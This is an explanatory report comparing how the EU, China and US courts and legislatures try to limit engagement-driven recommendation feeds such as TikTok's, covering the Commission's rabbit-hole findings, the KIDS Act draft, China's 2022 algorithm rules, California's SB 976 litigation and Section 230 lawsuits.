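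In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission criticised TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission considered screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and parental controls ineffective because parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to TechSpot's *Europe is coming after infinite scroll*. In the same article, Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute said the eventual remedy could be anything from different default settings to a ban on a particular feature.

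The European Commission's July findings concerned privacy, but one of the changes it wants would limit what TikTok's ranker may show. TikTok lets 16- and 17-year-olds make their posts available for recommendation to any user. The Commission wants it to stop putting any minor's posts in other people's "For You" feeds. Software can enforce that rule by checking the age on the author's account, without classifying the videos.

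In November the Commission turned to how TikTok personalises its feed. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a major social media platform's engagement-based recommender. Investigators chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, from trends such as "SkinnyTok" and "what I eat in a day". Officials said these could look harmless one at a time but become damaging when a vulnerable person saw hundreds.

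In its findings, the EU accuses TikTok of not adequately assessing how its ranker could lead people into rabbit holes, and of having safeguards that don't work well enough. According to the press release quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the system treats repeated viewing of weight-loss videos as a sign of interest and recommends more, and TikTok's measures for varying the feed "do not sufficiently reduce how often similar content is recommended". Officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while.

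According to Martin, investigators studied about 20,000 videos, consulted specialists in mental health and system design, and obtained TikTok's internal documents. They said they didn't need the exact algorithm. They kept their testing methods secret so that platforms couldn't game them, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from judging how strong the evidence is. If each test account watched 200 videos, for instance, 20,000 videos would amount to 100 sessions. Those sessions could show what the feed does to a user who behaves in a certain way, but only the company's own records could show how many real users get such a feed.

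TikTok said the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and misrepresented its platform's architecture and its commitment to safety. It can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators. The findings remain preliminary. A final decision could bring a fine, but the case could also end with binding commitments from TikTok, as the part about advertising transparency did in December 2025.

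Critics think the process is too slow. In *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie counts the November findings as the fifth preliminary set in the TikTok proceedings and notes that the company has not yet faced far-reaching consequences. The group argues that the Commission could already intervene. The DSA allows interim measures in urgent cases where users risk serious damage, but the Commission would have to choose a specific change to the ranker before it had finished hearing TikTok's defence.

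### Why removal figures can't show whether spacing works

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes how TikTok's risk report for 2025 deals with "Concentrated Content", the company's term for similar videos that may become harmful through repetition. In the report, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing can affect well-being even when every video complies with its rules.

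TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are meant to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report doesn't state how much repetition the models allow. TikTok says it adjusts the amount "based on the latest information", so outsiders have no fixed standard to test the feed against.

TikTok also gives one set of ratings to a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks", which includes long sessions, comparison with other people and dangerous challenges as well as repeated content. It rates their severity as medium-high, their probability as likely, and the overall risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. The category's overall rating could fall because TikTok got better at finding dangerous challenges, even if teenagers saw just as many dieting videos as before.

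TikTok supports the lower rating by citing its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion deals with videos that TikTok doesn't remove. In the hypothetical figures below, a platform starts with 30 lawful dieting videos in every 100 that a teenager sees.

| Situation | Lawful dieting videos per 100 | Rule-breaking videos removed |
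|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 1,000 |
| Spacing works, removals stay the same | 10 | 1,000 |
| Spacing fails, removals double | 30 | 2,000 |

A regulator who saw only the removal figures would conclude that the platform had made no progress in the second case and a lot in the third. To test the spacing tool, the regulator would need to know how often users, especially the heaviest viewers, get several similar videos close together with and without the tool. Isola also points out that TikTok reports how many people use its controls but not whether the controls change what they see.

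TikTok may have had the right comparison. An internal review, reported by Bloomberg and relayed by Martin, described a control group of about 10% of users who didn't get design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. One of them, 16-year-old Chase Nasca, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review can't establish that the feed caused his death, but the case shows a serious problem with using holdouts to check compliance. If a company has good reason to think a safeguard protects teenagers, it is hard to justify withholding it from some of them for a year. A fairer design would compare two levels of protection, or introduce the safeguard in stages and measure the difference during the rollout.

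### Whether the changes would work on TikTok

Turning off viewing time as a signal is the most concrete change the Commission wants. It would stop the ranker from responding directly when someone lingers on a video they would rather not have seen, although the company could still predict much of that behaviour from other data.

Likes are a harder problem, because a ban on using viewing data would leave them in place. Le and colleagues steered TikTok's feed towards sad videos about mental health by liking them and skipping everything else. Skipping is a form of viewing data, so a ban might have weakened the effect, but the ranker could still have used the likes to find similar videos. A teenager who is drawn to dieting videos will often like them, save them and follow the people who make them. In its press release, the Commission names both likes and viewing as part of the problem but proposes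 to disable only viewing time as a signal.

Giving explicit preferences more weight would help people who want to stop seeing a topic. Tests have produced different results on how much TikTok already helps them. The Commission found that the ranker prioritizes viewing time over a request to see less, and its officials said the effect of the "Not Interested" button wears off. But the button worked well in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment, where the accounts tapped it every time. Both results could be right if the button works while people keep pressing it and their old habits return once they stop. The Commission would have to publish more of its tests to settle this.

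A rule about repetition would apply to viewing time, likes and follows. The Commission has asked TikTok for a less repetitive feed but has not set a numerical limit. It could accept a commitment to such a limit, which an auditor could check by counting.

### The KIDS Act

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would make some of its expectations about minors binding. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* emphasises a minimum age of 15 for opening one's own social media account, but it also contains detailed rules on ranking. Officials told Martin that the investigation of TikTok had directly inspired one of these rules.

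The proposal focuses on design partly for legal reasons. Dreyer explains that protecting young people from harmful media has traditionally meant judging individual pieces of content, which EU countries treat as a matter of national culture. The EU has limited power over such judgments. Recommender systems, notifications and default settings work in much the same way whatever content they deliver, so the Commission can regulate them as part of the single market. A ranking constraint is therefore easier for the EU to adopt than a common European list of harmful videos.

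Article 10 covers recommender systems. The table follows Rijo's (2026) account of the draft, *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*.

| What platforms would have to do for minors | Kind of limit | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Give "primary weight" to preferences that users state | Objective | How much weight is primary |
| Disable by default any recommendation driven by implicit signals | Data | Who may turn it back on |
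| Stop relying on personal data from outside the service | Data | How far data from inside the service can replace it |
| Avoid suggesting content that poses a risk, including through repetition | What the ranker may show | How much repetition is a risk |
| Measure quality, safety and mental-health outcomes | Effects | Which results would count as failure |

The rule on implicit signals applies only "by default", which makes it weaker than the ban press reports have described. If a 16-year-old can turn those recommendations back on with one tap, the company has an incentive to encourage it. Officials described the rule to Martin as a prohibition on relying *solely* on engagement signals. A ranker that gave 99% of its weight to engagement and 1% to a survey would satisfy that description, but not the text as Rijo reports it. Parliament and the national governments will therefore have to decide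 which version they want.

"Primary weight" is also open to interpretation. Suppose a ranker gives a weight of 1 to a user's stated interest in a topic and 0.9 to each of five predicted actions, such as liking, commenting and sharing. For a video with a stated interest of 0.5 and a probability of 0.2 for each action, stated interest contributes 0.5 to the score and the five actions together contribute 0.9. Stated interest has the largest single weight but supplies only 36% of the score. A clear rule would require stated interest to supply more than half of the score.

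The effect of Article 10 also depends on whether the law treats a like as an explicit signal, as researchers usually do. If it does, a platform could comply and still build a feed around likes, which the Knight-Georgetown Institute lists among the attention-maximising measures it wants platforms to stop optimising for.

The rules on stated preferences and repetition can also conflict. A teenager with an eating disorder may choose dieting as a favourite topic, and a ranker that gave this choice primary weight would show more dieting videos. The rule on repetition would then have to override the stated preference. This is defensible for a 14-year-old, but someone has to draw up a list of topics on which a teenager's choice doesn't count.

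A more general objection is that explicit signals require effort from users. Most teenagers will answer few surveys and rarely open a settings page. In its comments on the earlier guidelines, the Knight-Georgetown Institute asked the Commission to explain how platforms should use predictions based on explicit preferences, and to require platforms to optimise for long-term user value. Predictions would reduce the burden on each teenager, because a few thousand survey answers could improve everyone's feed. But they would also bring back some of the inference that the ban on implicit signals is supposed to prevent.

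In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament call for stricter rules for minors that would ban engagement-based recommenders and stop recommender systems from showing them content based on profiling. Such a ban would be simpler to state than Article 10, but it would leave teenagers with feeds sorted by time, popularity or their own searches, which have the same weaknesses for them as for adults.

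### Who the KIDS Act would cover

According to Galissaire (2026), *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*, the design rules would apply to every user unless the platform had established that the user was over 18. An adult who didn't go through an age check could therefore get the teenagers' feed. If many adults declined the check, a rule written for minors would change ranking for a large part of the population. Researchers could then compare adults who got the teenagers' feed with those who didn't, although people who refuse age checks probably differ from those who accept them.

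Ranking also affects who may have an account. The minimum age of 15 applies to services with at least one of five risky features. Two of these are a recommender system based on profiling and recommendations from outside a user's existing connections. The others are livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, and design that encourages uninterrupted use. Dreyer observes that every large platform has at least one of them, so the age limit would apply to all of them in practice.

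A company could admit younger children by building a service without any of the five. For example, a photo app might qualify if it showed only friends' posts in chronological order and stopped when the user had seen them all. Such a rule rewards companies for giving up engagement ranking, whereas Article 10 only punishes them for ranking in the wrong way. The reward may be too small to matter, since a service without recommendations would struggle to attract children away from the services older teenagers use.

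Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that under the proposal "it is for platforms to show they are safe by design". This could help in cases that are hard to prove, like the one against TikTok, where investigators spent two and a half years developing their methods. But a company would choose much of the evidence for its own safety, and TikTok's removal figures show how little such evidence can prove. The proposal would work better if regulators also specified what to measure.

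Enforcement would run mainly through the system set up for the DSA. Galissaire warns that the same feature could fall under the DSA, the KIDS Act, the AI Act and consumer law at once, so several authorities would need to coordinate. The proposal isn't yet law. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* invites comments on it, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can amend it and must both approve it.

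### The Digital Fairness Act

The DSA and the KIDS Act leave a gap for adults on smaller services, which have to explain their rankers but not assess the risks those rankers create. The *Digital Fairness Act*, a proposed EU consumer law, could partly fill this gap. The European Commission presented it in November 2026 with a directive to simplify existing rules. Shortly before it was published, Isola expected it to require companies to give consumers accessible and effective ways to turn off features that can encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

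A right to turn features off would again work only if people used it. In its February findings against TikTok, the Commission criticised tools that users can easily dismiss or that take time and skill to set up. Controls would be more useful if the user's choice persisted, as the Dutch court required for the non-profiled feed, but they would still be most helpful to people who already recognise that they have a problem.

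Autoplay and infinite scroll determine how easily a session continues, but not which videos appear in it. Someone who turned off both could still get the same run of dieting videos, one tap at a time. Controls over these features therefore complement ranking constraints but can't replace them.

### China's 2022 rules

China adopted detailed rules on ranking before most of the DSA applied. Four agencies led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Provisions on the Administration of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services*, which took effect on March 1, 2022. The provisions cover shopping, food delivery and search as well as social media.

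Several Chinese provisions resemble European ones. Article 16 requires companies to tell users about the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their recommendation services. Article 17 requires companies to offer an option that doesn't target personal characteristics, or a convenient way to turn off algorithmic recommendations. Article 38 of the DSA has a similar requirement, but it applies only to the largest platforms. Article 17 also requires companies to let users select or delete the tags a service has attached to them, so someone could remove "weight loss" from their profile directly.

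Other provisions go further than the DSA. Article 8 prohibits models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Article 10 forbids companies to record illegal or harmful keywords as a user's interests and recommend content on that basis. Article 12 encourages but doesn't require companies to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar content, which is roughly what TikTok's dispersion models are supposed to do.

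Companies whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people have to file details of their algorithms with the CAC. The CAC published a first list of 30 algorithms, with short descriptions, in August 2022. According to the entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, the ranker estimates users' interests from actions such as clicks, comments and likes. This description is about as informative as the disclosure Article 27 of the DSA requires. The CAC can demand more detail in the confidential part of the filing, but the public can't use that detail to check a feed.

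### Campaigns and penalties in China

The CAC enforces its rules largely through campaigns, periods in which it orders companies to inspect themselves and correct specified problems. A 2022 campaign covered algorithms in general. Another, from November 2024 to February 2025, targeted "information cocoons", the Chinese term for feeds that keep narrowing. The CAC told platforms to offer more varied content, banned them from pushing highly similar material to hook users, and required proper "not interested" controls.

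These resemble the Commission's complaints about TikTok two years later. European officials said their enforcement action was, to their knowledge, the first of its kind in the world. That is accurate only if "of its kind" means a formal case against one company's engagement-based ranker, because China had already ordered a whole industry to correct the same fault.

The campaign's effect is hard to judge because most of the public evidence comes from official announcements and companies' descriptions of their own improvements. In 2025 Douyin published an explanation of its ranker, which uses essentially the same formula as X's. The explanation confirms how the ranker works but doesn't show whether a typical user now sees fewer similar videos.

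China's 2022 rules allow fines of only up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), whereas the EU's maximum of 6% of turnover would be $600 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. But other Chinese laws allow larger fines, and the CAC can also suspend parts of a service or have an app removed from stores. A company that depends on the regulator's goodwill has reason to comply before it is fined.

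### Ranking as a political instrument

The 2022 rules also use ranking to promote the state's views. Article 6 requires companies to uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy", phrases the Communist Party uses for material that supports its outlook. Article 11 requires them to present such material in prominent places, including home pages, trending lists and pop-up windows. Mathematically, this is a minimum, like a required share of news, and the software can meet it by adding a bonus to the ranking score of every approved post.

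The rules forbid companies to manipulate trending lists or use algorithms to influence public opinion. Combined with Article 11, this ban reserves that influence for the state, though on its own it would be a reasonable protection against a platform owner with a political agenda. The regulator, the CAC, is not independent of the people whose message the ranker has to promote, because it also serves as the office of a Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping.

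Enforcement has followed the same priorities. In September 2025 the CAC disciplined Weibo, Kuaishou and the social app Xiaohongshu over trending lists that gave too much space to celebrity gossip. The same month it began a two-month campaign against posts that stir up negative emotions. Its targets included incitement to hostility and violence, and pessimistic claims such as "hard work is useless", a common complaint among young people who can't find jobs.

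The same software that limits sad or hopeless videos could protect a depressed teenager from an endless stream of them or hide discontent about the economy. The European findings concern repetition in one person's feed, and TikTok can see the evidence and challenge a final decision before the EU's courts. A Chinese user has no comparable way to find out whether a post about unemployment lost its audience because the feed had become repetitive or because the CAC disliked its message. A numerical cap on similar posts, applied to all topics and open to outside audits, would be much harder to use to suppress discontent than a duty to reduce "negative" content.

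## American law and the free-speech objection

An American company can challenge a limit on its ranker under the First Amendment, which bars the government from restricting speech without a strong justification. The outcome depends largely on whether ranking is the platform's own speech, like an editor's choice of articles, or conduct that a state may regulate like any other business practice.

If a law does restrict speech, judges ask whether the restriction depends on what the speech is about. A content-based law faces strict scrutiny, which means the government must show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. Few laws pass this test. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, which means it must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. A cap on dieting videos is content-based because it names a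 topic, whereas a limit of three posts per author is content-neutral.

### Keller's argument about amplification

Keller (2021), in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, argues that American legislators gain very little extra room to regulate from the popular view that platforms are responsible for what they choose to amplify but not for what their users say. A private company may host a post and decline to recommend it, but the government can't order it to do so just because the post would stay online. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Playboy* (2000) that a law burdening speech because of its content faces the same scrutiny as a ban. The law in that case applied to cable operators and led most of them to show sexually explicit channels only at night, but it was the programmer who sued and won. In the same way, a law that made platforms demote lawful posts would restrict the people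 who wrote them.

Another problem is that a law limited to illegal posts would still lead platforms to demote lawful ones, because platforms tend to avoid legal risk. Suppose a post earns a platform $2 in advertising and has a 1% chance of costing it $10,000 in damages. The expected cost is $100, so the platform will demote the post even though it is 99% likely to be lawful. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave booksellers a similar incentive. Keller adds that if platforms could reliably recognise illegal posts, the sensible rule would be to delete them. If they can't, a duty to demote will also affect lawful posts.

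The free-speech objection is a serious difficulty for Cobbe and Singh's case for regulating recommendations of lawful but harmful material. A conspiracy video keeps its First Amendment protection even when a ranker shows it to a large audience. But the objection applies mainly to rules that single out certain content. Keller is more hopeful about neutral rules, such as a numerical circuit breaker that slows any fast-spreading post, and most hopeful about laws based on privacy or competition. A privacy law could restrict the personal data a ranker uses, whatever the posts are about.

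Keller was a lawyer at Google until 2015 and acknowledges that this may influence the analysis. But large platforms would not choose the options Keller prefers. Keller expects them to fight privacy and competition rules hardest, because those rules would hurt them most.

### What Moody v. NetChoice decided

Three years later, the Supreme Court considered the platforms' own rights. Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting how large platforms could moderate posts, partly because politicians believed the companies were suppressing conservative views. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and X, challenged both laws.

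In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. NetChoice had brought facial challenges, which ask a court to strike down a law for everyone, so it had to show that each law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweighed its constitutional ones. An as-applied challenge concerns only the company that sues and is usually easier to prove.

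The majority nevertheless explained that Facebook and YouTube express themselves when they apply their content standards to their main feeds. It relied on the Court's earlier rulings that Florida couldn't make a newspaper print a politician's reply and that Massachusetts couldn't make parade organisers include a group whose message they didn't want to convey. A law forcing a platform to include a minimum share of credible news would probably fail for the same reason.

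The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protects feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without independent content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether it protects a ranking algorithm that just shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

Large platforms don't fit neatly into that category. In the earlier example of three posts, a ranker that adds up predicted likes and comments responds only to users' behaviour. If the company also lowers the hostile post's score because it disapproves of hostility, it applies its own standard. Most real feeds do both, so courts have to decide whether they can separate the two.

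### What California's SB 976 forbids

California passed SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, in 2024. The law bars companies from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without verified parental consent. It defines an addictive feed as one that selects or prioritises users' posts based on information provided by the minor or associated with the minor or the minor's device. Davila (2026), the federal judge who has heard the challenges, summarises the exceptions in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*. They lead to the following results for a 15-year-old whose parents haven't consented.

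| Feed | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| Newest posts from accounts the teenager follows | Yes |
| Most popular posts on the platform | Yes |
| Videos that match a search | Yes, if the platform doesn't store the search terms with the user's data |
| Next video in a creator's series | Yes, if it doesn't play automatically |
| Posts from followed accounts, ranked by the chance that this teenager will comment | No |
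| Videos similar to those the teenager watched yesterday | No |

Many data limits let a company replace a banned signal with a permitted one, but the law does not. A platform may use a teenager's follows to show posts from those accounts, but not to infer an interest in dieting videos from strangers.

The law is also stricter than the EU's proposed KIDS Act in one respect. A teenager may ask a platform to prioritise or block particular posts, but the platform would apparently need parental consent to use the teenager's survey answers when ranking other posts. The law therefore restricts some of the explicit signals that European officials want platforms to use more.

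Companies must also give parents a tool that limits access to a personalised feed to one hour a day by default, and another that lets them make a non-personalised feed the default. A parent who consents can restore the personalised feed and change the time limit. Because the restriction applies by default, it protects children whose parents never change the settings. But until 2027 it covers only users the company actually knows are minors.

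### The Ninth Circuit's 2025 ruling

NetChoice sued before the law took effect. A district court blocked parts of it, and in September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on most of what remained. The table combines the two courts' decisions as Nelson (2025) describes them in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*.

| Rule for minors | Result |
|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalised feeds | The courts didn't block it |
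| No like counts by default | The Ninth Circuit blocked it as content-based |
| Private accounts by default | The Ninth Circuit upheld it under intermediate scrutiny |
| Limits on notifications at certain hours | The district court blocked them, and the state didn't appeal |
| Annual reports on the number of minors | The district court blocked them, and the state didn't appeal |
| Age checks from 2027 | The courts considered a challenge premature |

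The ruling on feeds left open whether ranking is speech. According to Nelson, a personalised algorithm may express a platform's message or merely reflect users' preferences back to them. The more it carries out human editorial instructions, the more likely the First Amendment is to protect it. A court would have to examine each company's algorithm, and NetChoice had provided declarations about only a few of its members' services. It also hadn't shown how the law affected the many other services it might cover. Nelson's examples include chess.com, Airbnb and the Wall Street Journal's website.

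The decision on like counts shows how little room states have to regulate. California can't forbid a platform to show a minor that 5,000 people liked a post, because that restricts a particular piece of information. The court thought the state could instead encourage voluntary filters or educate families about them.

Laws that would make platforms publish their ranking weights could meet the same fate as the annual reports, because a court may treat compulsory disclosure as forced speech. In a separate 2024 case, X persuaded the Ninth Circuit to block California's requirement that platforms report how they moderate categories such as hate speech. Requiring platforms to publish a number is easier to defend than requiring them to explain a contested policy, but detailed risk reports like those the DSA requires would be difficult to defend in American courts.

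### A mirror or a message

The Ninth Circuit had asked for evidence about individual companies, and in November 2025 Meta, Google and TikTok each filed its own suit. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its "expressive choices" affect every feed on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. On August 5, 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules while the cases proceed.

Each company had described its feed as a message to the user, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that models predict what is interesting from each user's history, rather than the companies deciding it, so the feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". People at the companies did choose to maximise engagement, but in Davila's view that choice isn't an expressive message either.

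Davila contrasted personalised ranking with moderation. When a company bans hate speech, people decide in advance that such posts are bad, and the ban expresses that judgement. A ranker can fill someone's feed with cat videos without anyone at the company having an opinion about them. The companies argued that moderation and personalisation are too intertwined to separate. Davila found that they usually happen at different stages: content rules first determine which posts are eligible, and predictions then determine their order. SB 976 doesn't change the content rules or require a company to carry any post it dislikes.

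The description fits the basic ranking formula well, since a sum of predicted likes and comments contains no term for what a post is about. Actual rankers also include judgements about content in their scoring, so it fits them less well. In 2021, Facebook changed the weights on predicted actions for political posts. In 2018, it gave extra weight to interactions between friends because it thought these were better for people. A court could reasonably see editorial judgement in both changes.

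If the higher courts accept Davila's distinction, they will also have to decide how much editorial judgement makes a whole feed expressive. If a small amount were enough, a company could escape regulation by adding a minor content-based adjustment to an engagement ranker. Davila held that one moderation decision doesn't make everything in a feed expressive. But a rule that ignored editorial judgement altogether would give little protection to a platform that seriously tried to promote civil discussion, for example by ranking for approval across party lines.

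The companies also relied on their users' right to receive information. Davila answered that minors can still search for any video, unlike viewers in the *Playboy* case, who couldn't get the channels for much of the day. Search isn't a full substitute, because nobody can search for a creator they have never heard of. TikTok says in its complaint that Americans uploaded more than 7 billion videos in 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*). But the law allows a popularity feed, which can also introduce new creators.

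### The appeal

The companies appealed and asked Davila to suspend the feed rules during the appeal. MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026) reports that Davila refused again on August 21, finding that the companies hadn't shown that complying in the meantime would cause them irreparable harm. Meta had said the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026).

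The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects mainly on behalf of teenagers. *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes the brief EFF filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups argue that the law stops young people from using tools that help them find other people's speech unless a parent gives permission. This objection doesn't depend on whether ranking is expressive. If a state forbade teenagers to use a library catalogue, they would have more trouble finding books, even if the catalogue had no message of its own.

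In a brief supporting the platforms, law professors including the dean of UC Berkeley's law school argue that the First Amendment protects judgements about whether individual messages fit together in a compilation (quoted in MediaPost's *Watchdogs, Experts*, 2026). This describes a newspaper's front page well, but it is less convincing for a feed that a model assembles one prediction at a time, unless the company can point to a rule about how the posts should fit together.

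MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) reports that California replied in October that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". In the earlier appeal, the California Attorney General (2025) had argued that SB 976 should face intermediate scrutiny at most. The law could therefore survive even if the state loses the argument about expression. The Ninth Circuit has already rejected NetChoice's claims that the whole law is content-based because it focuses on social media and makes an exception for shopping and review sites, although it called the exception a close question.

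Under intermediate scrutiny, the evidence of harm would matter much more. California could cite findings that chronological feeds reduce time spent and exposure to uncivil posts. But the main experiments studied adults and didn't test whether such a feed improves teenagers' mental health. Davila didn't need to weigh that evidence after finding that the feeds probably weren't expressive.

Rijo wrote that the appeal was still pending on November 6, 2026, and that the law could be enforced in the meantime. TikTok has also sued over a second, stricter California law. Davila's decisions are preliminary, and Davila noted that further evidence could show that the feed rules are unconstitutional. Other states may still copy the approach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, describes the August ruling as a template for regulating engagement-driven feeds.

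### New York's SAFE for Kids Act

New York passed the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in June 2024. Like California's law, it requires parental consent before a platform can give a minor a feed based on the minor's data, and it defines an addictive feed in much the same way.

| | California's SB 976 | New York's SAFE for Kids Act |
|---|---|---|
| Feed based on a minor's data | Needs parental consent | Needs parental consent |
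| Default time limit | One hour a day for personalised feeds | None |
| Notifications | A court blocked the restrictions | Need parental consent between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| Start of age checks | January 2027 | 180 days after the state issues final rules |

New York also forbids platforms from degrading their service or charging more because they can't provide a personalised feed. This addresses a weakness in the EU's rules, which let a company offer a non-profiled feed that is easy to find but unpleasant to use. A regulator would still have to distinguish deliberate neglect from the loss of quality that comes with removing personalisation.

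In September 2025, New York's attorney general proposed rules that would cover platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds. For example, a chess site whose users spend five minutes of every hour on recommended posts and the rest playing would be exempt, because the posts take up only about 8% of their time. A threshold like this would have answered some of the Ninth Circuit's questions about how far California's law reaches.

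Under the proposed rules, a platform would also need a minor's approval before asking a parent for consent, and it wouldn't have to show the parent what the minor had searched for. This would protect a teenager who looks up information about sexuality or abuse at home. It wouldn't satisfy the EFF's objection, because a parent could still refuse consent.

### Section 230 and recommendations

State laws prohibit certain conduct by companies in advance. People who believe a feed has already harmed them can sue for damages, but they must overcome Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed it in 1996 so that websites could host and moderate other people's posts without facing the same liability as the people who wrote them. Its main provision bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory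 claim on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook.

Courts disagree about whether a recommendation counts as publishing someone else's information. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that it does and dismissed claims that Facebook's algorithms had helped Hamas by bringing its posts to interested users. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) but decided the case without answering it.

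In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), by contrast, the Third Circuit denied TikTok immunity for recommending a "Blackout Challenge" video on the "For You" page of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after imitating it. The court reasoned that if a platform's selection of posts is its own expression, as the Supreme Court had just said in *Moody*, then a recommendation is the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching.

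The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). The daughter of a pastor killed in the 2015 Charleston church attack claimed that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. The court held that arranging and sorting posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 barred the claim.

Platforms call ranking their own speech when a state tries to regulate it, but the publication of other people's speech when a victim sues. These positions can be consistent. A newspaper expresses itself by choosing which readers' letters to print, and Congress could protect that choice from liability. Section 230 was meant to cover the decisions publishers ordinarily make, so the Third Circuit's reasoning is vulnerable.

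Davila thought TikTok's feed probably expresses nothing, while the Third Circuit treated its recommendations as TikTok's own expression.

| Courts' view of ranking | A state's limit on the ranker | A victim's claim for damages |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's own speech | Must pass First Amendment scrutiny | May escape Section 230, but the First Amendment can still be a defence |
| Publishing other people's speech | Must pass First Amendment scrutiny if the selection is expressive | Section 230 probably bars it |
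| A mirror with no message | Easier to defend | Depends on whether the court still regards it as publishing |

### Lawsuits over design

Some plaintiffs avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its users' posts. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed parents whose sons had died in a high-speed crash to sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The claim concerned a feature Snap had built and didn't depend on what anyone had posted.

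Recommendations are a harder case than a speed filter because they work by delivering posts. A lawyer can argue that endless scrolling keeps a teenager awake whatever the videos contain. But a claim that the ranker sent a teenager 300 dieting videos is partly about the videos, so a court could treat it as an attempt to hold the company liable for their content.

Thousands of people, school districts and states have nevertheless sued over addictive design. According to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026), the Ninth Circuit let about 2,400 of the federal cases proceed in August 2026 without deciding how Section 230 applies to them. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the court considered Meta's appeal premature because Section 230 can protect a company from liability, but not from being sued. Meta can still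 raise the defence later.

Two juries had already found against Meta in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in total. The judge had told them not to hold the companies responsible for what other people posted. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law, in a case about children's safety on its services.

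These verdicts don't establish that ranking caused the harm. The Los Angeles case combined recommendations with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, and the award isn't divided among them. Other claims have failed. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that a California appeals court declined to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts.

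Damages could still change companies' behaviour. If all 2,400 federal cases ended in awards of $6 million each, the total would be $14.4 billion, although many will probably fail or settle for less. Damages don't set a limit on how many similar videos a company can show, and the company may respond by changing whichever feature looks worst to a jury. A settlement can be more specific, as Meta's August 2026 agreement on time limits for American teenagers was.

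### Designs that could survive

The limits most likely to survive in court either apply to every post regardless of content or restrict the data a company uses about its users. The table gives a forecast based on the cases so far, but it is rough because courts have directly tested only the first of these designs.

| Design | Legal prospects | Likely effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent before using a minor's data | Good so far, with an appeal pending | Less tailoring and probably less use, but popular harmful posts remain |
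| Slower spread for every post | Fairly good | More time for moderators, little effect on repetition |
| Cap on the weight of predicted comments | Uncertain, but neutral about content | Less reward for provocation |
| Minimum gap between similar posts on any subject | Uncertain, because software has to compare what posts contain | Fewer long runs of similar videos |
| Cap on dieting videos for minors | Poor, because it names a lawful topic | A direct limit on repeated exposure |
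| Cap on hostile political posts | Very poor | Slightly less hostility between parties |

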